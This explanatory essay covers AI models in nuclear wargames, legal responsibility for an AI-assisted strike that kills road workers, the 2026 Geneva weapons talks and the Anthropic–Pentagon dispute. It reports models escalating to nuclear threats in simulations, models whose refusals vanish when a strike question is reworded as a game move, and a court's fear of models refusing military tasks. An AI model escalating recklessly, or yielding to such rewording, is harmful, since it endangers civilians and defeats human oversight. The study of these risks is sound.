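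Payne's results show that the game alone cannot explain the escalation. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear signal. The rules may push all players to escalate, with the model determining how far they go. League and Dawson propose a direct test, in which one fixed model plays the same scenario a few hundred times while the researchers vary the goals and the method of choosing moves. The test would be inexpensive, and until someone runs it, a percentage from any one game is weak evidence about models in general.

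Small changes in wording can also affect how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) gives nine models an identical history of nine rounds of escalation and asks for one final decision, changing only the language of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same choice appeared as a move in an academic game. So a refusal in a safety test does not show what a model will recommend to staff who phrase the question differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

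Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened before. If a model treats a nuclear crisis as a familiar story, its moves may reflect how such stories usually go. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* objects that abstract contests between models offer little insight into real escalation. It favors concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model military doctrine and historical cases. This makes the game more realistic, but the choice of documents may steer the result.

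Nobody could die in any of these games, and the same is true of games with human players. League and Dawson point out that games give people a strong bias towards action. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game, players who followed existing American strategy ended up in a nuclear war with about half a billion simulated deaths. But the political scientist Reid Pauly examined Pentagon games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Human players can escalate disastrously, but they seem to do so far less regularly than Payne's models did.

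The role-play objection is weaker when the question is how a model would perform as an adviser, because a staff officer who asks for a plan also gives the model a role, an objective and often a deadline. If explicit objectives make models escalate, the concern remains, since military headquarters always have objectives. But escalation caused by instructions may be easier to correct than escalation learned in training, because the staff can rewrite an instruction but can't retrain the model.

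Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises might escalate, while keeping people in charge of launch decisions. A model whose suggestions are reliably aggressive could help planners anticipate what an aggressive opponent would try, but it would be dangerous if they treated those suggestions as advice. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials might come to follow such advice with little thought, but the players in their simulation and in Payne's were all models, so no human leader could reject a recommendation. To measure that risk, researchers would have to put experienced officials through the same crisis, with and without a model's advice, and compare how far each group escalates.

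## Who is legally responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong

Software cannot stand trial or pay damages, so when someone is killed after an operator relied on its output, the relatives have to look for a responsible person, government or company. Suppose an American officer approves a missile strike on a roadside vehicle that her screen labels "tank" with a score of 77 per cent. The vehicle is an excavator, and the missile destroys it and kills its driver and three road workers. Their relatives could try to hold the officer, her commander, the United States and the software supplier responsible, but they would have to prove something different against each.

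### The officer who approved the strike

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. If they still doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that he is. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023.

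Neither text sets a minimum probability. If an officer approved 100 nominations, each accurately scored at 77 per cent, about 23 would be wrong. Whether she may accept that risk depends on the danger and on what else she could do. She could probably wait for a drone if the "tank" was parked, but not if it was about to fire on troops.

Courts judge an officer by the information she had at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. This standard protects an officer who makes an honest mistake, but it protects her much less if she could have checked her information and didn't.

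Failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. The International Criminal Court's statute requires an intentional attack on civilians, and the officer thought she was attacking a tank. The court's judges have generally read the statute to exclude recklessness. The United States is not a member, so the court could normally hear the case only if the strike took place in a country that accepts its jurisdiction.

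The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did accept recklessness, in the case of a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Under that standard, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew of a serious risk to civilians and went ahead anyway. The score on her screen would help prove that she knew, so an army that hides the software's uncertainty and shows only the word "tank" makes its officers harder to convict.

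American military law has lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, that cover negligence. But after an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 people and nobody faced criminal charges. Military investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of war, but did not call it a war crime because those personnel had not known that the building was a hospital. In the Minab case, the UN mission found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", but to convict an individual, a prosecutor would need to prove what that person knew.

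### Her commander

Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a commander can be guilty of crimes his subordinates commit only if he had effective control over them, knew or had reason to find out about the crimes, and did not do what he reasonably could to prevent or punish them. He is not liable on this basis if the subordinate made an honest mistake, because the subordinate committed no crime and software cannot commit one.

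Relatives would have a stronger case if they focused on the commander's own decisions. He may have set the number of nominations each officer had to handle and sent the drones elsewhere. If his staff had told him that 10 of the last 40 nominations on that road were wrong and he changed nothing, an investigator could argue that he himself failed to take precautions.

A commander might be at less legal risk if he never asked for an automated system's error rate. The Yugoslavia tribunal held a commander responsible only if he had information that should have alerted him, and did not require him to go looking for it. The International Criminal Court's "should have known" standard is stricter and may require him to ask.

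### The United States

The state's responsibility is much easier to show. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The relatives would not have to prove which program or person made the mistake, because an American crew fired the missile. They would still have to show that the United States broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. If they succeeded, the United States would owe full reparation.

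It is hard to find a court that can hear a claim against a state, because foreign courts generally may not judge its military acts and the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both states. In 1989 Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. Iran relied on treaties about civil aviation, but no comparable treaty covers road workers.

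The judges never ruled, because the United States and Iran settled in 1996, after the families had waited more than seven years. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others, but it did not admit legal liability.

Governments can also pay voluntarily. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments to civilians harmed by its operations. At the Iran Air average of about $249,000 per victim, $3 million would cover 12 deaths.

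### The supplier and Koohi v. United States

Some of the Flight 655 families had also sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat "during time of war", and the judges applied this to the fighting in the Gulf although Congress had not declared war. The bar applied whether those who selected the target acted "wisely or foolishly".

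The judges extended this protection to the companies. They reasoned that Congress did not want anyone to owe a duty of reasonable care to the people American forces fire at, and that a lawsuit over the design of Aegis would create such a duty. As a result, no jury considered whether the ship's large screens should have shown altitude, although the Navy's investigator had recommended that change.

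Without this protection, relatives of the road workers would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. The supplier could reply that the army chose the sensors, set the score at which the software nominates a target and trained the officer. Palantir gave a similar answer about Minab when it said it was not responsible for the data in Maven.

American contractors have another defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch. A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. This defence fits a trained classifier less well than a hatch, because an army can specify how often the classifier should be right, but nobody specifies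 the internal numbers that make it mistake an excavator for a tank.

*Koohi* does not depend on specifications, so it could protect the supplier even where *Boyle* does not. American courts have since disagreed about how far *Koohi* protects contractors who broke the government's instructions.

### The responsibility gap

All four parties could therefore escape legal responsibility, though each contributed to the deaths. Philosophers have also asked whether anyone is morally responsible when a machine that learns causes harm.

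*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that a person can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A programmer who writes fixed rules can do this, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody can predict it. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on situations its maker never saw. The paper concludes that neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to deserve the blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm they cause.

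In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such choices. The commander did not order this one and could not have foreseen it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

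The usual reply is that using an unpredictable weapon is itself a choice. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling each engagement. If a commander orders 200 attacks with a weapon that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time, he should expect about ten mistakes, even though he cannot know which attacks will go wrong. He can be held responsible for accepting that risk, much as an artillery commander is held responsible for firing inaccurate shells near a village.

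This reply is convincing if someone has measured the weapon's error rate. If nobody has, the commander can still be held responsible for using an untested weapon. The remaining case is a well-tested weapon that fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, which can also happen with an ordinary missile.

In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed making states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons without proof that any person was at fault. This would compensate victims, but it would not meet Sparrow's requirement that there be someone to blame.

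The relatives in the excavator case would have faced almost the same problems with intent, immunity and finding a court if a human informant had mistakenly reported a tank. Software makes matters worse mainly because investigators can question an informant about what he saw but cannot get reasons from a classifier.

### The operator who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that people will blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers instead of the person using it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

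The case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits her description. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's argument doesn't mean such operators are innocent, since watching the road was this driver's job. But the company had decided to rely on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that mostly drove itself.

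In the excavator case, the log records the officer's name and her approval as the decision, but it does not include the engineers who reduced the seismic recording to a one-line message. An army that wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to end its inquiry with her, much as the Army board blamed a Patriot officer for not aborting an interceptor within seconds.

### Rules on human control

Rules made in advance could require commanders to give such an officer the time and information to check. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 only partly does this, because a person can meet its requirement for human judgement when deciding to deploy the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this person must also determine that forces will use the weapon with "appropriate care" and according to the law of war.

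The directive applies to weapon systems and excludes other systems. It mentions software that finds, identifies or ranks targets, but only as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon. A separate program such as Maven, which nominates targets for many weapons, therefore seems to fall outside it. Even if the Pentagon counted Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, Maven would generally not need the review by senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons. The revision that the president ordered in June 2026 could change this.

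Congress has mostly asked for information. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons. A 2024 law requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 Congress had passed no law on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be. Congress could cut off money for particular uses, or write the directive into law so that a defence secretary could not weaken it alone.

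The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for stricter rules, including a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians. These limits would not cover the excavator strike, because a person approved it.

"Meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, could cover it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, suggested that such control requires three things:

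- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon properly, and its operators have had proper training.

The officer made a conscious decision, but she arguably failed the second test because she could not tell that both sensors had produced the same error.

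Critics object that the phrase "meaningful human control" is so vague that any government can claim to exercise it. American officials have argued that "control" wrongly suggests steering a weapon by hand, even though a missile that guides itself may hit fewer civilians than an unguided bomb. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a very demanding standard could rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as homing torpedoes. These are good reasons to define the standard by what a person must know and be able to check.

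### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to start negotiating a treaty at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Its members last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995.

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice". According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries supported a binding agreement and about a dozen opposed one, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

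The main positions at the conference were as follows:

| States | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within a year |
| China, Iran, Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or were willing to |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| United States | Opposed a mandate for a binding treaty |
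| Russia | Refused to "negotiate" at all |

Most of these positions come from a Guardian article, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) and the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine relay. RBC-Ukraine also lists European states in general among the supporters of a protocol, which is hard to reconcile with the British, French and German position.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and later an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions".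 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft proposed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled and that the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept.

Under the final decision, a group of government experts will develop the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross regretted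 the missed opportunity and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations, Anews also reported.

Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments negotiated the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions outside the weapons convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. The states with the most advanced autonomous weapons might likewise not join a treaty on them.

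Such a treaty might not affect the excavator strike anyway. According to RBC-Ukraine, a draft that experts discussed in September required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement could have covered decision-support systems, but the American and Russian delegations had it removed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also use a contract to limit how its system is used. American defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, under a policy that allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order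 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not questioning the military's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

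The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said the company had told him the military would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Writing for a think tank that sided with the government, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain. A commander who has built a plan around a model has good reason to worry that the supplier might object partway through.

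In late February and early March 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive contracts, and Hegseth applied it under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in one case. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. The company's limits on use existed only in the contract, so it could not enforce them through the software.

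In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the law before it depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk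 Label*.

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The Pentagon can test each new version before using it, but no test can cover every request a soldier might make.

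Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. That day, Michael said that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic banned battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations.

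Whoever wins, Anthropic's limits would not have prevented the excavator strike, because an officer approved the target. The Pentagon can also buy from other companies, and Hegseth told Anthropic that those companies had never raised such concerns. Limits like these would be more effective if all major suppliers adopted them or Congress made them law.

The company's warnings could still matter in a later inquiry. If a supplier has told an army in writing that its model is unreliable for a certain task, a commander who uses it for that task can hardly claim he didn't know the risk. The warning would also help the supplier meet the third condition in *Boyle*.

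### The records an investigator would need

Lisa Ling, a former technician in the US Air Force's drone programme, asked whether relying on AI in these networks could make it impossible to investigate war crimes (Ling, 2024, *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare*). The answer depends largely on what the army stores at the moment of approval. For the excavator strike, an investigator would need at least five records:

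| Record | What it could show | Whose responsibility it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the data | Which sensor readings and database entries the software used, and when someone last checked them | The state and the commander |
| Model version and output | The label and score, and whether "excavator" came a close second | The supplier |
| Time spent | How long the officer had the nomination open, and how many others were waiting | The commander |
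| Alternatives shown | Whether her screen offered a second look, a delay or another target | The commander and the supplier |
| Reasons for approval | What she believed about the vehicle, and any doubts she had | The officer |

The army must store the model's output, because engineers may replace the model before an inquiry begins, and a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. It should also keep the old model so that investigators can test whether it often misclassifies excavators as tanks. The original seismic recording would be valuable too, but the roadside sensor would have to save it.

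These records would take little storage or staff time. At 50 megabytes per target, records for the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If approving officers spent 30 seconds typing a reason for each target, this would take 108 hours over the 38-day campaign, or less than three hours a day in total.

The records have limits as evidence. The time a nomination stays open on a screen does not measure the officer's attention, since she may be answering the phone. Officers in a hurry may also paste the same reason into every approval, though an investigator who found 400 identical reasons would learn something about how carefully the unit was checking.

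An army under investigation also has a motive to lose or alter its records. To make this harder, the army could give an inspector outside the chain of command a short digital fingerprint computed from each day's log. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but if someone later changed even one entry, the log would no longer match it.
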